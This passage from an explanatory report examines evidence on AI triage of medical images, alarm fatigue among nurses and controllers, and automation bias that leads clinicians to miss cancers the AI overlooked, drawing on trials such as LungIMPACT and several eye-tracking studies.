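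With 558 cancers, the trial could not detect a small effect. Its confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% faster (about eight days out of 46) to 16% slower. Even if the 13 hours saved in reporting had all carried through to diagnosis, they would have shortened the 46 days by only about 1%. Flagged X-rays probably gained more than 13 hours, because that figure is for all X-rays, but the gain would have to be many times larger to shorten a six-week wait noticeably.

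The reporting figures seem to conflict with the rule that ranking only shifts waiting time from one case to another. Three-quarters of reports were ready within 93 hours on prioritisation days and within 99 hours on other days, so even the slower reports did not take longer. Staff may have taken time from other work to report X-rays faster. The study design may also have exaggerated the gain. Reports typically took a day or two, so X-rays from neighbouring days were often waiting together, and flagged ones from a prioritisation day could overtake those from a day without it. A hospital that used prioritisation every day would not get that part of the benefit.

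In the trial, the AI had marked the X-rays of 55 patients with cancer, about one in ten, as normal. Staff reported an abnormality in 22 of the 55, and those patients were diagnosed after a median of 50 days, compared with 38 days when both the AI and staff had found something abnormal. That difference could be due to chance. Staff had also reported the other 33 X-rays as normal, and those patients were diagnosed after a median of 177 days.

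A further 53 patients had X-rays that the AI marked as abnormal but staff reported as normal, and they waited 106 days. Some of these cancers were probably hard or impossible to see on an X-ray. Even so, the delays after a normal report lasted months, while prioritisation changed reporting times by hours. Staff may also look less carefully at an X-ray that the AI has marked as normal, and a maximum-wait rule would not prevent that.

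### Faster reports, same appointments

The London hospital trust UCLH, which led LungIMPACT, quotes the principal investigator, Nick Woznitza: "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next" (UCLH, 2026). After the report, someone has to tell the patient, book a CT scan, find a clinic appointment and add the case to the agenda for a meeting of specialists.

NHS guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. Across the trial, staff performed only 172 CT scans on the same day as the X-ray, 88 with prioritisation and 84 without. They performed 477 within 72 hours, split almost equally between the two groups. Nationally, the median wait in April 2025 was 15 days for a chest CT scan and two days for an X-ray report.

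Fixed schedules can also prevent most patients from benefiting from slightly faster results. If the specialists meet once a week, a patient whose results are ready 13 hours earlier makes an earlier meeting only if the deadline falls within those 13 hours. About one patient in 13 would gain a week, and the others would gain nothing.

A smaller trial, which did not use AI, had suggested a larger benefit was possible. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest*, Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues (2022) randomised half-day sessions at Homerton University Hospital in London. In some sessions, a radiographer reported each X-ray before the patient left, and patients with suspicious results could have a CT scan the same day. In the other sessions, a radiographer reported within 24 hours. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days with immediate reporting and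 63 days without it.

Faster reporting cannot explain much of this difference, because reports in the comparison sessions already took a median of only one hour. The immediate sessions shortened reporting by about an hour but diagnosis by about a month. The immediate sessions differed in that patients were still in the building and could go straight to the CT scanner. Fifteen patients with lung cancer had a CT scan the same day.

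The month's difference in median time to diagnosis is uncertain because the trial covered one hospital and only 49 cancers, and the slowest quarter of diagnoses took at least 70 days with immediate reporting and 78 without it. However, a neighbouring hospital without immediate reporting also had a median of 63 days, although from only 11 cancers.

The LungIMPACT team suggests combining the two approaches. A person would immediately check each case the AI flags, and a confirmed abnormality would trigger a set of further tests. This would require CT capacity as well as software. If a hospital offers same-day scans without adding scanner time, the delay moves from reporting to scanning, and patients already booked wait longer.

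### Where faster reading has helped

Ranking is most likely to help when reading is the slow step and a team is ready to act on the result. Stroke care nearly meets these conditions, because a specialist team is on call and brain tissue dies within minutes. El Rai and colleagues cite results that link stroke software to the team being notified 22 minutes sooner.

The FDA's 2023 queueing paper estimates how such time savings could benefit patients. It uses an earlier finding that 3.9% of stroke patients have less disability for every 15 minutes sooner that treatment begins, so a saving of 40 minutes would benefit about 11%. But the estimate assumes that treatment speeds up by as much as reading does, and in LungIMPACT no step after the report got measurably faster.

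For bleeding in the brain, how much time triage saves depends heavily on the original wait. El Rai and colleagues cite a drop in detection time from 512 minutes to 19. At the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, according to Health Imaging, reordering the worklist cut the wait from 15.75 minutes to 12.01, which is about the reduction the formulas give for a radiologist who is busy half the time. Pop-up notifications about the same kind of finding did not change the wait, so alerts that don't reorder the work may have no effect on waiting times.

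For collapsed lung, the finding that gained most in the Hamburg simulation, Radiology Business' *Real-world use of AI algorithm for collapsed lung cuts radiologist reporting times* reports that the median reporting time fell from 186 minutes to 100 at one institution. Petry, Lansky and colleagues (2022), in *Decreased Hospital Length of Stay for ICH and PE*, found shorter hospital stays for patients with brain bleeding or lung clots after a Los Angeles hospital introduced AI ranking. They compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements in care may have contributed. A shorter stay also does not show that more patients survived.

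AI can shorten the wait for everyone if it also reduces the work per scan. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (2026) tested this at Changi General Hospital in Singapore. Eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival, without AI. At least four weeks later, they reported the same X-rays from a ranked list, using software that drafted each report. The median time to complete a report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds overall, and to 12 seconds for normal X-rays. Average turnaround fell in every category, including normal X-rays, which ranking alone would have delayed.

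The size of the improvement is less certain. Turnaround fell from 876 minutes to 82, but it was measured from the start of a reporting session, and the paper warns against treating it as a patient's waiting time. The first round was also part of the department's live work, while the second used saved X-rays that the radiologists had already seen. They often had to correct the AI's drafts, removing at least one suggested finding in 47% of cases. Accepting a draft in 12 seconds shortens the queue for everyone but gives the radiologist little time to notice what the AI has missed.

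## Do staff respond worse when most alerts are false?

A nurse can leave an alarm unanswered, whereas a radiologist working through a ranked list eventually reads every scan. Hospitals often blame unanswered alarms on alert fatigue, since most alerts are false. Laboratory experiments support this explanation fairly well, but the evidence from hospitals is harder to interpret because nurses may also have good reasons not to respond.

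### Alarms in the laboratory

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with cockpit alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as they expected them to be true, which is called probability matching. The rest answered all of the alarms or none.

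Matching, or answering alarms at the same rate as they are true, is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. If 75% of alarms are true, a student who answers every alarm makes the right choice 75% of the time. A student who answers 75% of them at random is right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25) and misses a quarter of the real events. If 25% are true, a student who matches misses three-quarters of the real events.

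People ignore fewer alarms if they can check them before acting. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 participants, in which the share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. In the first experiment, participants could not check the alarms, and when half or fewer were true, most participants left a significant number unanswered. In the second, they could look at the underlying data, although this took time away from another task, and they ignored far fewer alarms. The benefit remained when checking took more effort, but it depended on how much other work participants had.

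### Nurses on video

A nurse can check an alarm too, but often only by walking to the room. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) measured how long this took at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. They filmed 40 sessions with 36 nurses, 210 hours in all, using up to six cameras in each patient's room. Research assistants and a physician reviewed the video and counted an alarm as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. By that definition, 87% of the alarms for clinical conditions in intensive care and 99% of those on the general ward were non-actionable.

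The team then looked at 647 potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They compared the response time for each one with the number of non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

| Non-actionable alarms in the past two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
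|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30 to 79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more non-actionable alarms as after fewer than 30. However, only 27 alarms followed 80 or more non-actionable ones, and the difference between this group and the middle group could be due to chance. On the ward, the median hardly changed as non-actionable alarms increased, but the slowest responses became much slower.

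This pattern fits alert fatigue, but it has other possible explanations. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness. They also counted only earlier alarms from the same patient, so slower responses may reflect what nurses had learned about that patient. A nurse who has seen 80 alarms from one child that needed no action may reasonably finish giving another patient's medication before responding to the next. The response times are also rough, because timing stopped when the nurse entered the room or looked through a window or door, so a routine visit could count as a response.

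The group's later, larger study covered 100 patients and 38 nurses over 551 hours and analyzed several influences on response time together, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) lists how long a nurse had been working, how severe the patient's condition was, the number of patients per nurse, and physical and mental fatigue. Some of these factors suggest that staff were tired, and others that they were deciding where to go first.

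### Desensitised, or short of time?

Nurses may respond less because repeated exposure desensitises them, even to alarms that matter. In that case, fewer alarms should restore their response. Nurses may instead be rationing their time by going where they expect to be needed. Fewer alarms would still help then, but so would more nurses or better information about each alarm. In the 2015 study, the messages on nurses' phones gave only the room number and the word "monitor". Adding the heart rate and the trace might have helped nurses decide which alarms to answer, even with the same number of alarms.

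A study in a Dutch newborn intensive care unit supports the idea that nurses ration their responses to alarms. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, recorded 5,451 critical alarms from ten infants on video. When no nurse was in the room, one arrived within 90 seconds for 26% of alarms. Nurses who came within that time took a median of 55 seconds, but the median low-oxygen alarm lasted only ten, so most low-oxygen alarms would have stopped before anyone could reach the infant.

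The nurses were more likely to respond to longer alarms, and they responded faster to unstable infants than to those with chronic illnesses. Nurses who had simply become numb to alarms would be unlikely to make these distinctions. However, the nurses' responses did not always match the apparent danger. The odds of a response to a ventilator alarm, a category that includes disconnected tubing, were about a third of those for a low-oxygen alarm.

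Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two similar explanations for alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. One was overload, when clinicians have too much information to sort through. The other was desensitisation, when they respond less to the same alert over time. The records contained almost 1.3 million reminders about care such as vaccinations and blood tests.

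Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. Both results are consistent with overload. Desensitisation would make acceptance decline over time, but acceptance of six newly introduced reminders showed no such decline. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year also made no difference to acceptance, but an annual total is a poor measure of how rushed each visit was.

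Other results conflict. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, which looks like desensitisation. They also cite a review that found no relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. Clinicians may also treat a vaccination reminder, which can wait, quite differently from an alarm for a child who has stopped breathing.

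Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) found no sign of alert fatigue among air traffic controllers in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*. They examined radar records from five control centres for 497 alerts warning that two aircraft were about to come too close together. Of these alerts, 47% were false. At centres with more false alerts, controllers were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert appeared.

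The controllers were watching the same aircraft on radar, so they could judge an alert at a glance, and more than half of their alerts were true. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true and much more slowly when 25% were. The controllers' alerts were well above that range, while the Philadelphia nurses' alarms were far below it, with 13% actionable in intensive care and 1% on the ward. The air traffic results show that staff can tolerate many false alerts when checking is easy, but they don't show how hospital staff respond when 99 alarms in 100 need no action.

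There is good evidence that nurses answer some alarms late, but only weak evidence that exposure to false alarms by itself causes the delay. Rationing responses can still harm patients, because a nurse who correctly expects most alarms to be false will also be late for a real one.

### Asking staff about fatigue

Questionnaires may not measure how staff respond to alarms. Joshi and colleagues also surveyed 56 nurses from the newborn unit. The nurses considered most critical alarms relevant and did not feel that they received more alarms than they could handle. These answers suggest a unit without alarm fatigue, but the 26% response rate in the video suggests a serious problem. What the nurses reported about their own behaviour was more consistent with the video, as only 23% said that they went straight to the room.

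Low reported fatigue can also mean that staff do not rely on the alerts. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said that the record system produced no effective alerts, so staff did not rely on them and "there's no fatigue involved". A hospital that judged its alerts by a fatigue questionnaire could rate this system well.

### Cutting alarms without AI

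Hospitals can remove many alarms by changing the settings on their monitors. *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Bedside Experience by Reducing Nonactionable Alarms* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2024) describes this change in a cardiac unit and an intensive care unit at a children's hospital in California. The researchers compared four weeks before the change with four weeks after it and another four weeks two years later. The median number of alarms per monitored patient-day fell by 75% in intensive care and 82% in the cardiac unit, and the reduction lasted.

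The team's earlier poster, *Mitigating Alarm Fatigue and Improving the Care Provider, Patient and Family Experience* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2022), lists the alarm settings. The monitor waited 60 seconds before sounding for blood oxygen of 80% to 89%, 30 seconds for 70% to 79% and 15 seconds for 60% to 69%, and sounded at once below 60%. The team also set the breathing-rate limits so wide that the alarm rarely sounded, but kept a separate alarm for breathing that had nearly stopped. The monitor sounded for extra heartbeats only when there were 20 a minute.

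The mean number of alarms of these three types fell by about two-thirds in both units, from 25.7 to 8.7 per patient-day in the cardiac unit and from 19.1 to 6.2 in intensive care. The first count was in summer 2019 and the second in autumn 2020, so the COVID-19 pandemic may have changed which children were in hospital. But such a change is unlikely to explain the whole fall, because the new settings removed alarms directly.

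Progress elsewhere has been slower. *Utilizing Data and Alarm Champions to Enhance Alarm Management* describes a paediatric project in which staff tailored alarm settings to each patient, with help from colleagues called alarm champions. The average number of alarms per bed per day fell from 178 to 97 over ten years, a 45% reduction.

### What an AI filter has to add

Developers usually compare an AI filter with a monitor on its existing settings, but a hospital could adjust those settings first. Suppose that lengthening the delay before an alarm sounds would remove 67 of every 100 alarms, and a filter on its own would remove 75. If those 75 include all 67 that the delay removes, adding the filter silences only eight more. The hospital would be accepting the filter's mistakes and running costs to silence those eight.

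Unlike a fixed delay, a filter could compare several signals to recognise a loose sensor, for example, and let an alarm for a real fall in oxygen sound immediately. But simple methods are not always much worse. In *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms*, the study of hospital care at home, the machine-learning model had an AUROC of 0.66 for a combined measure of patient safety, compared with 0.58 for the standard early-warning score and 0.56 for fixed limits. All three were closer to chance (0.5) than to perfect prediction (1.0).

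The value of a filter also depends on how staff chose alarms before they had it. In an invented example, ten of 100 alarms need action, and a filter removes one of those ten and 70 of the other 90. That leaves 29 alarms, nine of which (31%) need action.

- **If nurses match at random**, they answer 10% of alarms before the filter and find one of the ten patients who need them. Afterwards they answer 31% and find about three.
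- **If nurses already choose well**, they might find eight of the ten without the filter. If they find the same share of the remaining nine, they reach about seven.

In the first case, the filter nearly triples the number of patients who get help, even though it silences a real alarm. In the second, it saves the nurses much work, but one fewer patient gets a timely response unless the nurses use the saved time to answer more of the remaining alarms. A hospital therefore can't tell whether a filter would help until it knows how many real alarms its staff currently answer.

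Silencing real alarms can also do more harm than the fatigue it is meant to prevent. Wickens and Colcombe (2007) studied cockpit alerts in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* and concluded that systems prone to misses do enough harm to justify more false alarms. A system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the task people were doing at the same time. Staff may also stop checking for themselves if a system is very quiet.

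### Did fewer alarms improve care?

Yang and colleagues found no increase in rapid response calls, emergency transfers or resuscitations in either unit. This is reassuring about the new settings, but such events are rare enough that a small increase could go unnoticed. It also doesn't show that care improved. Nurses reported that they were better able to respond to alarms, but the study's main outcome was the number of alarms, and the researchers did not time nurses' responses. Families did not report better sleep.

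*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a before-and-after study, found that intensive care nurses responded better to alarms after receiving a manual on managing them. The share of alarms they handled effectively, by finding the cause and either dealing with it or telling a doctor, rose from 39% to 47%. The gain could be due to better knowledge, less noise or both. More than half of the alarms still got a late or inadequate response.

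Evidence from wearable monitors on hospital wards links adding alerts to worse staff responses. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) reviewed 48 studies that examined alerting and found mainly negative effects in 30 of them, including ignored alarms. In some hospitals, staff had deliberately turned alarms off. These studies suggest that new alerts can overwhelm ward staff, but not that removing existing alerts would make staff respond faster again.

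The Philadelphia figures give a rough idea of how large the benefit could be. In Bonafide and colleagues' model, which adjusted only for the number of recent non-actionable alarms, the typical response in intensive care took 8.5 minutes for patients with the most of these alarms and 2.8 minutes for those with the fewest. If the alarms caused the whole difference, cutting them from the highest level to the lowest would save almost six minutes per response. The true saving is probably smaller, because some of the delay may come from workload or from nurses' knowledge of the patient.

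A trial could settle this by randomly assigning some units to receive fewer alarms and measuring how quickly staff respond to those that need action. It would have to be large, because 20 filmed sessions on the Philadelphia ward captured only about 14 such alarms. At that rate, collecting 200 would take nearly 290 sessions.

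## Why do staff miss what the AI misses?

Nurses can still respond to an alarm that sounds, even if they are late. If the system wrongly fails to sound one, someone has to notice the problem unprompted, and experiments suggest that people notice less when they know software is also monitoring.

Automation bias causes two kinds of error, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) calls commission and omission. Commission means acting on a wrong alert, for example by giving antibiotics to a patient who has no infection. Omission means overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. Omission is the greater danger in triage. Staff who respond to a wrong alert may discover the mistake when they see the patient, but a patient without an alert gets no extra check, and staff may take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient is safe.

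### Ten readers and 60 mammograms

The most direct evidence on how staff miss what the AI misses comes from breast screening. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assess 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. They first read the mammograms without AI, then read them again six weeks later with commercial software that marks suspicious areas and scores each from 0 to 100.

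The team had chosen many cases that the software got wrong. The software had missed the cancer in 14 mammograms and wrongly marked 14 healthy ones. It had been right about the other 32, marking 26 cancers and clearing six healthy mammograms.

The software missed 14 cancers. Readers found a median of 71% of them (about ten) without AI and 39% (five or six) with it, although the images were the same.

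The readers also looked around slightly less. On these cancers, their eyes paused 0.44 times a second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib attributes the missed cancers to reduced search effort. But the pause rate fell by only 6%, while cancers found fell by 45%. People can also look straight at a cancer and dismiss it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes early research on chest X-rays in which only about 30% of errors happened because the radiologist never looked at the spot. In the rest, the radiologist looked at the spot but either did not recognise it or misjudged it. Some of Taib's readers may have suspected an area but dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

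The results for healthy mammograms are consistent with this. Even when the software had wrongly marked a healthy mammogram, readers made fewer false recalls with AI, and their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one example, in which the software's marks had scores of only 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did so with it. A low score may have reassured them as much as no mark. The readers may also have become more reluctant to recall women in general, which would explain part of the fall in sensitivity.

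The 39% is not an estimate for a working clinic, because it comes from a small study of one product in which 14 of the software's 20 negative results were wrong, a far higher share than in real screening. Staff in the LungIMPACT trial did catch a similar share (40%) of the lung cancers that the AI had marked as normal, but nobody read those X-rays without AI for comparison.

### Why independence matters

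Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers and a person also reads every scan. If the person's judgement is independent of the AI's, and they find 71% of the cancers it misses, they find about seven of the ten. A reader like those in Taib's study finds about four. A hospital that assumed independence would therefore expect about three missed cancers in every 100 but have about six.

Human and AI misses can also fail to be independent because the same cancers are hard for both to detect. A reader who finds 90% of all cancers may find fewer than 90% of those the AI misses. The 71% already accounts for this, because Taib and colleagues measured it on cancers the AI had missed. The further fall to 39% comes from reading with the AI.

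Two older experiments found similar falls. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) told radiologists that they were testing AI programs for chest X-rays, but the researchers had written the AI results themselves and labelled four lung cancers "normal". They also cite a mammogram study by Alberdi and colleagues that used computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of software.

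| Cancers that the software missed | Found without software | Found with software |
|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues, mammograms | 46% | 21% |
| Bernstein and colleagues, chest X-rays | 97% | 67% |
| Taib and colleagues, mammograms | 71% | 39% |

Detection fell by 25 to 32 percentage points in all three studies, even though the cancers differed greatly in difficulty. That agreement is partly luck, since Bernstein and colleagues studied only five radiologists and four missed cancers, and Alberdi and colleagues compared two different groups of readers.

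Before Taib's study, the best-known experiment on automation bias in breast screening was *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It tested 27 radiologists with what they believed was an AI system, which suggested a category for each mammogram on the standard scale for breast findings. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

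These falls show that radiologists at every level can follow bad advice, but they are little evidence of how often this happens at work, because the AI was simulated and was wrong 30% of the time. The study also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, rather than reading with and without AI, so it can't show how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made on their own.

People also follow wrong advice from other people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. So a second human reader who has seen the first reader's opinion may not be independent either.

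### When AI support helps

Another eye-tracking study found that AI made radiologists more accurate. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. Their average AUROC rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it. Sensitivity rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, although that increase could be due to chance.

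The eye movements help explain how both studies can be right. With AI, the radiologists looked directly at less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%) and spent longer on the cancers (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4). This helps if the software has marked the right place, but if it has marked nothing or the wrong place, the cancer lies in the area that now gets less attention. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers says a low AI score "likely reassured radiologists". AI marks don't always narrow the search, though. In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, radiologists took longer and looked at more of the lungs when the software drew boxes.

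The two studies also averaged over different cancers. Gommers and colleagues included all 75, while Taib's main result covers only those the AI missed. If an AI misses 10 of 100 cancers and the reader overlooks an extra 32% of those because they are unmarked, about three more cancers are missed. If the AI's marks help the reader find nine more of the other 90, the net gain is about six, close to the rise that Gommers and colleagues measured. But if the AI missed 35 of 100 cancers, as it did in Taib's test set, the same effect would lead the reader to miss about 11 more, and only the other 65 would have marks that could help offset that loss.

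A large trial suggests that AI support can be used in real screening without increasing missed cancers overall. Sánchez reports that in MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women) than with standard reading (1.76). Readers using AI may still have missed some cancers that they would have found without it.

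### Rare targets

People miss more targets when targets are rare. In the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. In cancer screening, the share of images containing a target is often well below 1%, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*.

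Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists reread 758 old mammograms from a Stockholm hospital, half from women with cancer. During the original screening, when cancer was rare, radiologists had found 61% of these cancers, with a specificity of 98%. The new readers found 81%, with a specificity of 67%, although they had less information about each woman. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed how common cancer was and became quicker to suspect it. Taib's readers may have done the same, so a reader in ordinary screening might recover fewer than seven of the ten cancers that an AI misses, even if the AI doesn't influence the reader.

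AI triage makes targets even rarer among the cases it does not flag. Suppose that 6 of 1,000 women have cancer, and that the AI flags 90% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy women. About one in 19 of the 105 flagged mammograms would show cancer, compared with about one in 1,500 of the other 895. A radiologist who read 100 unflagged mammograms a day would see one with cancer about once every 15 working days, and might not find out for months if they missed it. Because the AI is almost always right about the mammograms it does not flag, radiologists have little reason to doubt it and few chances to learn when they should.

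### Time pressure and experience

Rosbach and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure on 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. Half the images in each round had a time limit. AI improved the estimates overall, but in about 7% of cases the experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one after seeing bad advice. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

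Researchers often measure the influence of advice as a fraction:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60% and the expert settles on 50%, the expert has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.3 for advice in general, and 0.54 for family doctors who used AI to assess cancer risk. In their own analysis, which used a related statistical model, the AI's suggestion counted for almost as much as the expert's first estimate, and for more under time pressure. However, some other experiments found that people relied on automation less when they were short of time. None of this research tested how nurses decide whether to check a patient the AI hasn't flagged, but a nurse in a hurry has an obvious reason to rely on the lack of an alert.

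Experience seems to protect people better against wrong alerts than against missing ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, software falsely marked bulges in brain arteries on healthy scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without it. Taib's readers, who were also experienced, resisted false marks too, but they still overlooked cancers that the software had not marked. Experienced readers can examine a marked area and reject it, but when there is no mark, they have to search the whole image again.

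### Outlines and explanations

Bernstein and colleagues tested whether drawing a box around each suspicious area reduces the errors. Radiologists overlooked 33% of the cancers that the AI had called normal when they saw its results without boxes, and 21% when they saw boxes too. The AI had drawn no boxes around these cancers, so any help from the boxes must have been indirect. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes save effort on marked X-rays and leave radiologists more attention for the others. Practice is another possible reason, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same X-rays for the fourth time.

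Explanations of the AI's reasoning have mixed results. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, 73% of their diagnoses were correct. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanation was a heatmap showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used. According to *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith), one model predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density. Clinicians could have recognised the bias from this but generally did not.

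A smaller study of mammograms found a large benefit from heatmaps. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports on an experiment, led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane, that changed 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category. Six radiologists followed the wrong recommendation in 36% of cases without heatmaps and 18% with them. As in Bernstein's study, participants used the version with the extra help last. The heatmaps may also have revealed the false recommendations if they still reflected the model's original result. When the error is the model's own, the heatmap comes from the same faulty calculation. Heatmaps are also likely to help least with omission, because a model that has found nothing has little to highlight.

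### Telling staff that the AI is unsure

Software could withhold doubtful results and ask staff to decide for themselves, much like deferring an alarm for review. Developers often assume that people then behave as if there were no AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians, who decided on up to three treatments for each patient with breathing failure. Some clinicians saw the AI's wrong predictions. Others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those predictions, but still saw the AI's predictions for the patient's other possible conditions.

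| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. They may have taken the message shown instead to mean that the condition was unlikely, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Or the conditions with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily. For a ward, this suggests that a message saying the software cannot assess a patient should also tell staff to check the patient.

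### Training

Training in AI does not reliably prevent these errors. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received advice from a language model with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and they reasoned less accurately than those who received the advice without those errors. The trial included no untrained physicians, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

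Experience with AI may help more than a course. In the 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues, withholding predictions raised the share of missed treatments by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work, but by only two points among those who had. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so familiarity with AI may not explain the difference.

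### Looking first without the AI

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises trainees to form their own opinion before opening the AI's result, which he calls the easiest protection against being swayed by it. Kunar's experiments in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022) support this advice. People who searched a mammogram before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer cancers overall than people who saw the marks from the start, and raised no more false alarms. When people could choose whether to see the marks, few chose to.

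In Pesapane's own experiment, however, radiologists followed 36% of the AI's wrong recommendations when they saw its result first, and 34% when they saw it after their own reading. An independent first reading protects the patient only if the radiologist keeps a correct finding when the AI disagrees.

In the Stockholm study, the two readers changed their assessments from suspicious to normal 168 times between the round without AI and the round with it, and from normal to suspicious only six times. After discussing the flagged cases, the radiologists recalled 307 of the 379 women with cancer without AI and 284 with it. They recalled 39 of these women only without AI and 16 only with it, although some of these differences probably reflect ordinary variation between two readings. False recalls fell from 124 without AI to 53 with it.

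A clinic could rule that the AI may add a finding but never cancel one. If the Stockholm radiologists had recalled every woman they chose to recall in either round, with or without AI, they would have found 323 cancers, 39 more than in the round with AI. But they would also have made at least 124 false recalls, 71 more than in that round. They would have lost the time AI saved as well, because a separate first look requires both readings, which took an average of 21 seconds without AI and 13 with it.

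## What goes wrong in industrial control rooms?

A chemical plant keeps changing while its operator works out what is wrong, unlike a mammogram, which stays the same while a radiologist takes a second look. The alarms also come fastest when the operator is busiest.

On an ordinary day, a control room operator can get fewer alarms than a hospital nurse. In January 2022, one operator console at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, averaged about five alarms an hour. A nurse with four patients at the San Francisco rate would hear 31 an hour. But one failed cooling pump in a plant can set off alarms for flow, temperature, pressure and the levels in several vessels, while a loose sensor on one patient does not set off the next patient's monitor.

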